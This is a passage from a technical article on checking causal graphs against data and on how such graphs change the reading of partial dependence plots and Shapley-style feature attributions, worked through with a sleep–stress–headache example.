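*Robust causal inference using directed acyclic graphs* (Textor, van der Zander and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple test of whether X and Y are independent given Z. The analyst regresses X on Z and Y on Z, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. With linear regression, this correlation is the partial correlation of X and Y given Z.

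A linear test can reject a correct graph if the relationships are curved. Suppose Z is a standard Gaussian variable, and X and Y each equal Z² plus independent noise with variance 2. X and Y are independent given Z, but a straight line in Z predicts neither of them, so their partial correlation given Z is 0.5. A linear test can also fail to reject a wrong graph. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give an example in which a direct influence and a common cause cancel, leaving two variables with zero correlation. If the noise is not Gaussian, the variables are still dependent, but a test based on correlation can't detect this.

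Textor and colleagues recommend flexible regressions instead of linear ones for curved relations. For categorical variables, the usual method splits the sample into groups with the same values of the conditioning variables and tests within each group. Ankan and Textor (2022) warn in *A Simple Unified Approach to Testing High-Dimensional Conditional Independences* that this method quickly loses power as the number of conditioning variables grows, and they propose a test for categorical and ordinal data that loses less.

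*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that, for continuous variables, a conditional independence test that keeps its false alarm rate at 5% under every possible distribution has no useful power. Calibrating a test by shuffling the values of X partly avoids this problem. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) shows that a test calibrated this way is valid at any sample size when X is independent of Y and Z together. However, most graphs imply only that X is independent of Y given Z.

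Testing a large graph also requires a correction for multiple tests. Textor and colleagues use a graph of warm-up exercises and sports injuries that has 64 testable implications. If all 64 held, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about three false alarms. They recommend the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. Their example graph omits an arrow from team motivation to warm-up exercises that is present in the true process. The three tests that fail after correction all involve that pair, which shows the analyst where to look for the error.

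The cause of a failed test is often less obvious. Besides a wrong or missing arrow, Textor and colleagues list hidden common causes and measurement error. Suppose noisy neighbours affect headaches only through stress, as in the graph. Stress has a correlation of 0.6 with noisy neighbours and 0.5 with headaches, and random error makes up 20% of the variance in the stress questionnaire. Noisy neighbours and headaches then have a partial correlation of about 0.08 given the recorded stress score. A sample of 2,000 people would usually be large enough to reject the graph, even though it is correct.

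### How much a passed test is worth

A test that finds no association may simply have had too little data. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an association that exists. For a partial correlation r with k conditioning variables, the sample needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + k + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. With r = 0.1 and one conditioning variable, this is (2.80 / 0.1003)² + 4, or about 783 observations. With only 100 observations, the power is about 17%, so a graph that wrongly denies an association of this size would pass five times out of six.

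Correcting for multiple tests makes it even easier for a wrong graph to pass. In most research, a stricter threshold protects against false claims, but here a nonsignificant result counts in the graph's favor. If the analyst runs 64 tests and this association has the smallest p-value, its threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0008, and the power with 783 observations falls from 80% to about 29%.

Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, objects that discovery algorithms such as PC delete an arrow whenever a test fails to find an association, however weak the test. He proposes that the analyst choose the largest tolerable association, say 0.1, and remove the arrow only if the data rule out anything larger. With 100 observations and an estimated partial correlation of exactly zero, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.17, so the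 analyst keeps the arrow. With 783 observations and the same estimate, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, so the analyst can remove it.

The case for this caution is that an unnecessary arrow usually does less harm than a wrongly missing one. In Malinsky's example, an analyst assumes that only one of two background variables affects the treatment and adjusts for that one alone. If the other variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, the estimate is biased. Adjusting for both variables is correct whether or not it does. More generally, Malinsky shows that a set of variables valid for adjustment in a graph with extra arrows is also valid in the true graph, provided that every variable is measured. The extra arrows may make the estimate less precise.

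In very large samples, by contrast, tests can detect violations that may be too small to matter for any decision. With a million records, a partial correlation of 0.005 has a p-value below one in a million. Analysts should therefore report the size of each violation. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* plots an estimate and a 95% interval for every implied independence. *Etiology-specific variation in survival following non-traumatic spinal cord injury* reports a measure of misfit for each of six independences. All six are below its cutoff of 0.1, and the largest, 0.08, is between patients' age and the calendar period of injury. A cutoff like this doesn't show whether a missing arrow would change the conclusion, but the analyst can check by adding the doubtful arrow and estimating the effect again.

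### Graphs that independence tests cannot reject

A complete graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, implies no independences and so can't fail any of these tests. Passing them is therefore no evidence for its arrows. Assumptions about the equations can still make the graph testable. Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models*, derive constraints that linear equations impose on the data beyond any independences.

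Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class pass or fail the same tests, so a successful test of the chain from sleep to headaches supports the fork equally well. The choice among equivalent graphs may not matter for a particular question. Textor and colleagues examine a published graph of bilirubin and high blood pressure with 41 arrows. Its class contains 40 graphs, which differ in the direction of 11 arrows, but all 40 allow the same adjustment for the effect of bilirubin on blood pressure. All 40 allow the same adjustment for only 51 of the 136 exposure–outcome relationships that someone could study with this graph.

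### Shuffling the labels

Proposed graphs with more than a few variables usually fail some tests, and the number of failures is hard to interpret without a baseline. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, compare the proposed graph with copies that have the same arrows but randomly shuffled variable names. Each copy implies the same number of independences, with conditioning sets of the same sizes, so unreliable tests should affect all the copies about equally. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the proposed one. A small p-value supports the graph, because few random relabellings fit the data as well.

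The method also calculates how many shuffled graphs are equivalent to the original. If too many are, the test is not very informative. The chain of sleep, stress and headaches has six relabellings, and two of them keep stress in the middle, so even perfect data can't produce a p-value below one third. For the four-variable stress graph, two of the 24 relabellings leave it unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is about 8%. Both graphs are too small for this test at the 5% level, although ordinary independence tests could still reject them.

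Eulig and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets. The graph for the cloud services came from a map of which services call which, and the other graphs came from earlier research.

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Implied independences that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | 0.00 |
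| Delays in cloud services | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs did significantly better than random, even the car graph, which failed half of its tests. The method also detected poor graphs. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew every arrow among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On average, the resulting graphs were not significantly better than random at the 1% level when the experts knew 60% of the variables or fewer. On the protein data, graphs from two discovery algorithms, NOTEARS and CAM, were also not significantly better than random relabelling, but one from LiNGAM was.

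Beating random relabelling is a low standard for a graph that someone will use to choose a treatment. Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may seem easy to beat, but reply that many graphs fail to do so. The test is therefore useful for catching bad graphs, but the car result shows why passing it is weak support for any particular arrow.

### Learning graphs on overlapping subsets

Analysts can also check a graph from a discovery algorithm by rerunning the algorithm on fewer variables. Suppose stress and screen glare both cause headaches but are unrelated to each other. Given only these three variables, PC finds a collider at headaches and returns a graph in which stress causes headaches. Suppose also that work pressure increases stress but relieves headaches by another route, so that work pressure and headaches are uncorrelated overall. Given only work pressure, stress and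 headaches, PC finds a collider at stress and returns a graph in which headaches cause stress. The two results contradict each other, so the analyst can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true graph.

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) turn such contradictions into a score. They simulated 100 datasets that met all the assumptions of the RCD algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes. Even so, its graphs often contradicted one another. The score had a partial correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the full graph, controlling for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the better setting or an equally good one for 72% of the datasets.

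The score evaluates the algorithm's reliability on a dataset, not one particular graph. Faller and colleagues point out that the full graph may be correct even if the graphs from smaller subsets conflict with it. They also give no threshold for an acceptable score, and an algorithm can score perfectly by being uninformative. For example, if an algorithm orders variables by an arbitrary rule and assumes a hidden common cause for every pair, its graphs never conflict because they don't specify the size of any effect.

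Later methods make similar checks more demanding. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024) learns one graph without variable X and another without variable Y, then uses both to predict how X and Y are associated. On two real datasets, predictions based on a version of LiNGAM were worse than a simple baseline. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) scores how well PC's output agrees with its own test results. In simulations, the score levelled off at a lower value as the sample grew if PC's assumptions were false. Recalculating the score on growing portions of the data may therefore help distinguish a false assumption from a small sample.

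### Experiments, accidents and new environments

An experiment can test claims that independences in the survey cannot. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) describes an experimenter who hypothesizes that extra caffeine has no direct effect on grades once course load is controlled. If grades change when the experimenter holds course load fixed and raises caffeine intake, the graph is wrong.

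Such an experiment can be small. If the chain from sleep through stress to headaches is correct, setting two groups' sleep scores one unit apart would produce a difference of 0.4 in their headaches. A trial with about 170 people would have 80% power to detect that difference and thus distinguish the chain from the fork. The treatment must affect stress and headaches only through sleep, which may be difficult to achieve if people dislike the treatment.

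Unplanned anomalies can sometimes replace experiments in testing a graph. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use the principle that a weak anomaly rarely causes a strong one. Suppose a graph gives one web service's delay as the only cause of another's. During an incident, the first service has a delay that occurs once in 10 observations, but the second has one that occurs once in 100,000. If the second service was working normally, the chance of such a jump is typically at most 0.00001 / 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Either the second service was a source of the incident or the graph is probably wrong. The test therefore requires knowing where the incident began, or at least an upper limit on the number of places where it began.

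Orchard and colleagues applied their outlier tests and the label-shuffling test to a cloud application, using its reversed map of service dependencies as the causal graph. The graph did better than random relabellings in every scenario, but under heavy traffic the outlier tests rejected it for almost all the incidents, which is direct evidence that a graph can be better than random and still be wrong. For a laboratory light tunnel whose causal structure is well understood, the outlier tests rejected the graph no more often than expected by chance. Requiring an exact match with a graph learned by a discovery algorithm was much too strict, since it rejected nearly every graph in the simulations, including the true ones.

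Data from several hospitals can help detect hidden common causes. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) assumes that how doctors assign a treatment and how patients respond to it should vary independently between hospitals. If an unrecorded illness affects both treatment and outcome, the estimated relations for the two will tend to change together. In the paper's simulations, however, using the wrong form for the equations increased false alarms for every method tested, so an apparent hidden cause may instead reflect a badly chosen regression.

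### Negative controls

A negative control is a relation that should show no causal effect but would probably show an association if the suspected hidden cause were present. In a study of intensive care and survival, an analyst could test whether intensive care predicts how many times each patient saw a doctor in the previous year. Intensive care can't change past visits. If it still predicts those visits after adjustment for the measured common causes, the patients probably differ in some way that the graph omits, such as general frailty.

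Similarly, in the Coronary Drug Project, a gap in mortality between participants who adhered to placebo and those who did not remained after the original adjustment, which was a sign that the adjustment was inadequate.

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) applies a timing check to companies' recorded actions. Its method scores 0.658 when linking actions to later changes, where 0.5 would be chance. The score falls to 0.568 when the actions are paired with earlier changes, compared with an average of 0.540 when the timing of the actions is shifted at random. The difference between the last two scores has a p-value of 0.15, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out a small bias.

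Negative controls depend on causal assumptions of their own. If frailty affects survival but not doctor's visits, the control will miss it. The control can also raise a false alarm, for example if patients who live near the hospital see doctors more often and reach intensive care more easily, but distance has no other effect on survival.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When an analyst can't rule out a hidden common cause, they can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a widely used method for this in linear regression in 2020. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), the method describes a hidden cause by how much of the remaining variation in the treatment and in the outcome it explains.

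Suppose the sleep survey had not recorded stress. Regressing headaches on poor sleep gives a slope of 0.4. Let R²ₓ be the share of the variance in poor sleep that a hidden common cause explains, and let R²ᵧ be the share it explains of the variance in headaches left over after accounting for poor sleep. Using the scaling given in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), the size of the bias is

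bias = √(R²ᵧ × R²ₓ / (1 − R²ₓ)) × sd(headaches left over) / sd(poor sleep)

The standard deviations here are √0.84 ≈ 0.917 and 1. If the regression included other measured variables, every quantity in the formula would refer to what remains after accounting for them.

| Share of poor sleep explained | Share of remaining headaches explained | Bias | Lowest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
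| 35% | 35% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 64% | 11% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 16% | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |

The 35% in the second row is the robustness value. A hidden cause that explained 35% of both poor sleep and headaches would reduce the estimate to zero. The last row shows the extreme scenario, in which the hidden cause explains everything about headaches that poor sleep does not.

The third row describes stress in the fork, where it causes both poor sleep and headaches. The formula correctly gives a bias equal to the whole estimate. In the chain, stress has the same correlations but lies between sleep and headaches, so 0.4 is the true effect and needs no correction. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a common cause would bias the estimate, but the analyst has to know from other evidence that the variable is a common cause.

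Whether 35% is reassuring depends on how much plausible hidden causes could explain. Analysts often compare hidden causes with a measured variable, for instance by asking what effect a hidden cause as strong as age would have. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that bias from observed variables need not indicate the size of bias from unobserved ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that different definitions of relative importance lead to different robustness checks, and that data alone can't even rule out zero bias.

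The calculation is still useful, especially when it shows that a result is fragile. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the approach to machine learning estimators and applies it to the effect of petrol prices on demand. The robustness values are only about 1–2% once sampling error is included, and according to the paper, imperfectly measured income could plausibly overturn the result.

### Testing a graph on the data that suggested it

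Even a wrong graph tends to pass tests on the data used to draw it. In the earlier example, PC missed the correlation between work pressure and headaches in a sample of 100 people and produced a graph implying that the two are independent. Testing this on the same 100 people repeats the test that produced the error, so the graph is certain to pass. Testing it on a new sample of 100 would reveal the error about 71% of the time.

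Eulig and colleagues point out that evidence for a discovered graph can come only from independences that the algorithm did not use and that do not follow from those it did. The same problem arises when people revise a graph. *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023) found an unexpected association between age and communication in software projects and proposed adding an arrow between them. The change may be sensible, but the association that prompted it can't also count as a successful test of the revised graph.

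The usual remedy is to set some data aside before drawing the graph. An analyst who wants 783 observations for the test and as many for drawing the graph needs 1,566. If the graph is meant to explain a fitted model, the test records should also be excluded from the plots or importance scores that inspired the graph. Held-out records protect against chance patterns but not against a bias that both halves share. For example, if a hospital's admission policy biases its records, splitting them won't reveal the bias, but comparing them with records from a hospital with a different policy might.

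Recording the graph before testing it also helps, particularly when there is too little data to split. The record should include the implied independences, the tests, the size of violation that would count as failure and the date. *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* follows part of this procedure by building its graph from physiology and earlier research before testing 51 implied independences. If a test fails and the analyst changes the graph, the new version needs to be tested on new data.

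New evidence is much easier to get when the graph describes only how a model's inputs affect its prediction, because the analyst can run the model again. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes checking a forecasting model's graph one arrow at a time, using new queries to the model and held-out data.

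## Using the graph to read effect plots and feature attributions

A causal graph that has passed some tests can help an analyst interpret effect plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input, and feature attributions, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. Most software for either purpose runs without a graph, but the user still has to decide whether and how the other inputs change when one does. The right decision usually depends on which inputs cause which.

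### Partial dependence and the back-door criterion

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To draw one for an input X_S of a fitted model g, the analyst sets X_S to some value x_S in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs X_C as they are, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve

PD(x_S) = sum over x_C of g(x_S, x_C) × p(x_C)

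Zhao and Hastie noticed that Pearl had published the same formula in 1993 for another purpose. His back-door adjustment gives the average real outcome after an intervention:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = sum over x_C of E[Y | x_S, x_C] × p(x_C)

A well-fitted model's prediction g(x_S, x_C) is usually close to E[Y | x_S, x_C], the average outcome for cases with those inputs. The plot then shows the causal effect of X_S on Y, provided that the other inputs are a valid set to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion is a test of whether they are. It has two parts:

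- No variable in X_C is a descendant of X_S.
- X_C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X_S and Y that has an arrow into X_S.

"Blocks" has the same meaning as in d-separation. Roughly speaking, each back-door path corresponds to a common cause of X_S and Y.

The survey of poor sleep (X), stress (Z) and headaches (Y) shows what happens when the criterion fails. Three graphs fit its correlations equally well, and a good model learns g(x, z) = 0.5z whichever one is true. The partial dependence plot is therefore flat for sleep and has a slope of 0.5 for stress.

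| Graph | Input | Slope of plot | True effect on headaches | Back-door criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | Sleep | 0 | 0.4 | Fails, because sleep affects stress |
| Chain, X → Z → Y | Stress | 0.5 | 0.5 | Holds |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | Sleep | 0 | 0 | Holds |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | Stress | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails, because stress affects sleep |
| Reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y | Sleep | 0 | 0 | Holds |
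| Reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y | Stress | 0.5 | 0 | Fails, because headaches cause stress |

The plot for sleep is flat under the chain because it holds stress fixed, and sleep affects headaches only through stress. The plot for stress slopes upwards under the reversed chain because headaches cause stress.

Under the fork, the plot for stress shows the correct effect even though the criterion fails, because sleep has no effect on headaches there and holding it fixed does no harm. A plot that fails the criterion can still have the correct slope, but its causal interpretation is not guaranteed.

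Another option is to plot the average prediction among people who actually have each sleep score. That plot has a slope of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is correct under the chain but wrong under the other two graphs. Reading either plot correctly requires some view about the direction of the arrow between sleep and stress.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal interpretation: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the causal structure to defend the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot. The model must predict well even for combinations of features that rarely occur. For example, the plot for stress at z = 2 averages predictions over everyone's sleep scores, about half of which are below zero. Among people whose stress is 2, sleep scores average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about 4 in 1,000 are below zero. About half of the predictions in that average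 are therefore for combinations almost absent from the training data, and good accuracy on ordinary cases is little evidence that those predictions are accurate.

### House prices, headlines and back-door paths

For the Boston house prices, Zhao and Hastie assumed on their own judgment that the criterion held for air pollution. In their plots, the predicted price barely changes as the concentration of nitric oxides rises to about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, then drops. One of the three models, Bayesian additive regression trees, behaved oddly between 0.6 and 0.7. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld, who assembled the data in 1978 to estimate what people would pay for clean air, had assumed a smooth relation.

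An average can hide differences between areas, so Zhao and Hastie also drew a separate curve for each area, a method called individual conditional expectation. The random forest's curves all drop sharply at about the same point and have similar shapes. Zhao and Hastie conclude that pollution may have a sudden effect on price or may be a proxy for something else that does. The proxy explanation seems at least as likely, because house buyers can't detect small differences in nitric oxide levels, while the most polluted areas may well share some disadvantage that the dataset doesn't record.

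They separate two effects of distance from the city's employment centres on house prices. In the raw data, prices rise with distance, and they argue that this shows the total effect because none of the other variables is likely to cause an area's location. The individual curves, which hold crime and the other inputs fixed, fall with distance, though substantially only very close to the centres. Houses in the suburbs cost more overall, perhaps because crime is lower there, but between two otherwise similar areas buyers seem to pay more for the closer one. This second conclusion also requires that nothing outside the dataset affects both price and an intermediate variable such as crime.

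Time order gives a better reason for the criterion in another of their examples, a model of how often readers share news articles. The data cover 39,797 articles and 58 predictors. Editors usually choose the headline near the end, so the other predictors are unlikely to be its descendants in the graph. In the raw data, shares differ by up to 30% depending on the headline's tone, but in the partial dependence plot they differ by no more than 10%. The timing doesn't show that the 58 predictors block every back-door path, and the importance of the story could easily affect both the headline and the number of shares.

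Zhao and Hastie treat such plots as a source of hypotheses and warn against using them in place of a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Plots in which the other features respond

When an input affects other inputs, the analyst can include those effects in the plot. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen start with a structural causal model of the inputs and add the prediction as another variable, whose equation is the fitted model. For each row of data and each value on the horizontal axis, they set the chosen input to that value, recalculate its descendants using the row's noise terms, and record the fitted model's prediction.

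The average over all rows is the total dependence plot. In the sleep survey, the plot for sleep has a slope of 0.4 if poor sleep causes stress, and is flat if stress causes poor sleep. Either way, it now matches the true effect of sleep on headaches in the earlier table.

If the analyst resets the descendants to their observed values before running the model, the resulting plot shows direct dependence. Loftus and colleagues prove that this is the partial dependence plot. A partial dependence plot therefore always has one valid causal interpretation, as the direct effect of an input on the prediction. They stress that this interpretation applies to the prediction and not necessarily to the real outcome.

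That limit also applies to total dependence. Under the reversed chain, the total dependence plot for stress still has a slope of 0.5, although reducing stress would have no effect on headaches. Adding an arrow from headaches to stress would not help, because the plot shows how the prediction, not the headaches, responds to stress. A causal dependence plot accounts for inputs that affect other inputs, but it does not block back-door paths between an input and the outcome.

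Direct and total dependence can even have opposite signs. In one simulation, Loftus and colleagues let parental income P determine school funding F, and let both determine graduates' salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0 to 1.5 directly lowers the salary by 2.25 but raises it by 6.75 through funding, a net gain of 4.5. The total dependence plot for a random forest trained on these data rose steeply, fairly close to the true total effect. The forest's partial dependence plot rose slightly, although the true direct effect is negative. Income and funding move together so closely in the data that the forest could probably predict well without separating their effects.

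The same reversal appeared in real measurements of proteins in human cells. Loftus and colleagues took the graph from earlier biological work and trained a neural network to predict one protein from the others. As the protein PKA increased, the total dependence plot rose while the partial dependence plot fell. Two other popular methods that use no graph, accumulated local effects and SHAP (a package for Shapley attributions), also showed a decrease. Both plots described the network correctly, but a biologist deciding whether to raise or lower PKA would draw opposite conclusions from them.

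A causal dependence plot can also show the effect of a variable that isn't an input to the model. If a lender's model does not use an applicant's sex, but sex affects some of its inputs, an auditor with a causal model of those inputs can plot how the prediction depends on sex. A partial dependence plot can't do this because it can only vary the model's inputs.

The method requires a full set of equations for the chosen input's descendants, but not for the other features. In a simulation where X affects both M₁ and M₂, Loftus and colleagues supplied the wrong graph, M₁ → X → M₂, and the plots were misleading even though the fitted model had the right form. Under that graph, an intervention on X leaves M₁ unchanged, so the plot omits the effect of X through M₁.

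One proposal for an uncertain graph is to draw the plot for each candidate graph. In an example with a model that classifies breast tumours, the PC algorithm had left the edge between cell size and cell shape undirected. The apparent influence of cell shape depended on whether the graph had an arrow from size to shape, an arrow from shape to size, or no arrow. If the candidate graphs share a mistake, the true curve may still lie outside all the plotted curves.

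### Shapley attributions under two graphs

A Shapley attribution explains one prediction at a time. Imagine fixing the inputs at their actual values one after another, and recording how much the average prediction changes at each step. An input's attribution is its average change over all the orders in which one could do this. If v(S) is the average prediction once the inputs in the set S are fixed, the attribution of input i is

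φᵢ = average over orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

The attributions always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Methods differ in how they define v, and sometimes in which orders they use.

**Marginal** Shapley sets the inputs in S to their actual values and lets the rest vary as they do in the whole population. Janzing and colleagues defend this form for describing the model itself.

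Conditional Shapley averages only over cases that share the actual values of the inputs in S, so those inputs also carry information about any inputs correlated with them.

**Causal** Shapley, from Heskes and colleagues, intervenes on the features in S and lets their descendants respond as the graph requires.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed in 2020, usually keep the conditional averages but use only feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

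For a person whose sleep and stress scores are both 1, the model 0.5z predicts a headache score of 0.5. The average prediction is 0, so the attributions divide a difference of 0.5 between sleep and stress. In the marginal version, fixing sleep doesn't change the average prediction, and fixing stress raises it by 0.5.

In the conditional version, people with a sleep score of 1 have an average stress score of 0.8, so v(sleep) = 0.4. Sleep contributes 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.2. Stress contributes 0.5 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, which averages to 0.3.

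In the causal version, the direction of the arrow matters. If poor sleep causes stress, setting sleep to 1 raises average stress to 0.8, and the calculation is the same as in the conditional version. If stress causes poor sleep, setting sleep does not change stress, so sleep receives no attribution. The asymmetric version allows only one feature order under each graph.

| Attribution | If sleep causes stress: sleep | If sleep causes stress: stress | If stress causes poor sleep: sleep | If stress causes poor sleep: stress |
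|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Causal | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The data, model, person and prediction are the same throughout, and only the arrow between sleep and stress has changed. A claim that poor sleep accounts for 40% of this person's predicted headaches therefore depends on that arrow.

A wrong graph can also be worse than no graph. If stress causes poor sleep but the analyst assumes the opposite, causal Shapley gives sleep an attribution of 0.2 when it should be zero. Marginal Shapley, which uses no graph, gives the right answer here.

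A hidden common cause makes the causal and asymmetric versions differ in another way. Suppose a heavy workload causes both poor sleep and stress, and neither affects the other. Causal Shapley gives sleep 0, since changing sleep would not change stress. There is no causal order between sleep and stress, so asymmetric Shapley uses both orders and gives sleep 0.2, as the conditional version does.

None of these figures is the effect of changing a variable. If the chain is correct, raising the sleep score from 0 to 1 raises expected headaches by 0.4, but causal Shapley gives sleep 0.2 because sleep adds nothing in the half of the orders where stress is already fixed. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a model of heart attacks. A person's body mass index is 5 units above a baseline and they sleep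 2 hours less. Average effects of 1 percentage point per unit and 2 points per hour add up to 9 points, but the model's prediction for this person might rise by 11 because the two risks reinforce each other. An attribution has to divide all 11 points between body mass index and sleep, while average effects don't have to add up to the change in the prediction.

### Dividing the credit among arrows

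Asymmetric Shapley always fixes a cause before its effects. Sun and colleagues object that the cause then never gets any credit for its interaction with an effect, even when both feed directly into the model. They also object to causal Shapley, because fixing an effect on its own credits the effect with influence inherited from its cause.

Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to arrows instead of features. It fixes the value passed along one arrow at a time, without changing the feature's other outgoing arrows. A feature's attribution is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows. If sleep causes stress, the arrow from sleep to stress gets 0.4, the arrow from stress to the prediction gets 0.1, and the arrow from sleep to the prediction gets nothing. These totals match those from the asymmetric version, because 0.5z contains no interaction between sleep and stress. The two methods'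 totals differ when a model multiplies inputs or takes the larger of two.

To compare methods, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark by splitting each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies, one per arrow, and applying an asymmetric causal method to the enlarged graph. On simulated data with a neural network, DAG-SHAP's average error against this benchmark was 6.84. The other versions had errors of 19.80 (marginal), 31.02 (conditional), 58.75 (causal) and 78.92 (asymmetric). The benchmark itself divides credit by arrow, though, so a method designed to do the same was likely to score best. The results show that DAG-SHAP works as intended, but they don't show that other ways of dividing credit are wrong.

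DAG-SHAP assumes that the graph is known, so its more careful division of credit does not protect against a wrong arrow. The main experiments compare methods on one fixed graph per dataset, including graphs of census income and young men's wages whose arrows social scientists could dispute.

In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that also needs a fully directed graph, but they test what happens when that graph is wrong. The method extends integrated gradients, a standard technique for neural networks that moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each input's contribution along the way. The extension trains a second model to predict each feature from its causes. The causes get the credit for the predictable part of a feature's change, and the feature keeps the credit for the rest.

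In the sleep example, suppose both scores have a baseline of 0. If sleep causes stress, sleep predicts 0.8 of the one-unit rise in stress, so the attribution is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for sleep and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for stress. If stress causes sleep instead, the whole 0.5 is attributed to stress. The method tends to shift credit to features with no causes in the graph, and Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that this may undervalue features in the middle of the graph.

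The main advantage of causal integrated gradients is speed. Exact Shapley values require a number of calculations that grows exponentially with the number of features, and even sampled versions of causal Shapley took hours on problems that causal integrated gradients handled in minutes. This makes the method usable with thousands of genes, but nobody can review a graph of that size arrow by arrow, so the graph will almost certainly contain errors.

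### What happens when arrows are wrong

Michiels and colleagues deliberately corrupted a known graph. They used the program Dyngen to simulate developing cells, in which a "backbone" of regulatory genes drives development and a separate group of housekeeping genes plays no part in it. They trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed, ranked the genes by attribution, and checked how high the backbone regulators ranked. The score is based on the area under a recall curve, scaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, so it should not be read as the percentage of regulators found.

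With the correct graph the average score over five runs was 97.8. Changing the arrows among the backbone genes gave these scores:

| Extent of the change | Arrows removed | Arrows reversed | Spurious arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversing arrows did by far the most damage. A reversed arrow shifts attribution from the true cause to the wrong gene, as happened with sleep and stress. Changes among the housekeeping genes made almost no difference, and the score stayed above 96 for every such change Michiels and colleagues tried. An analyst with limited time should therefore first check the direction of arrows that lie on a route to the prediction.

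The small effect of spurious arrows probably would not carry over to most graphs drawn after fitting. Michiels and colleagues suggest that a spurious arrow carries no real signal, so the second model learns a weight near zero for it. They kept every true arrow and never created a loop, so each added "cause" was a non-descendant of the gene it pointed to. Under the Markov condition, it therefore gave no further information about that gene once the gene's true causes were known.

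A hidden common cause removes that protection. If workload causes both poor sleep and stress, and an analyst draws an arrow from sleep to stress, the second model will learn a weight of 0.8 and give sleep 0.4 of the credit. People usually draw arrows between variables that are associated, so their spurious arrows are likely to be of this harmful kind.

In a related simulation, Michiels and colleagues studied features with two causes. They compared the indirect effects from the learned second model with those from the true equations. With both causes in the graph, the median error was about 29% of the effect's size. When they deleted one cause, the median error rose to between 74% and 79%.

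All the tests with damaged graphs used simulated data and one attribution method. Michiels and colleagues also applied the method to real immune cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein. The true graph for these cells is unknown, so they took one from OmniPath, a database of known biological interactions. Their method ranked regulators that respond to interferon higher than integrated gradients or DeepSHAP did. But they decided which regulators respond by using a network inferred by another algorithm, SCENIC. The other two methods were also better at ranking the genes whose activity had changed most. Nobody has shown how much errors in OmniPath would alter these rankings.

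Michiels and colleagues tested whether the method merely takes the top genes from the graph and ignores the fitted model. They looked separately at simulated cells going through six different transitions, all with the same graph. The method ranked the right regulators highly in all six, while DeepSHAP did so in two and integrated gradients in none. The method's attributions therefore depend on the cell as well as the graph.

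### Finding the arrows that matter

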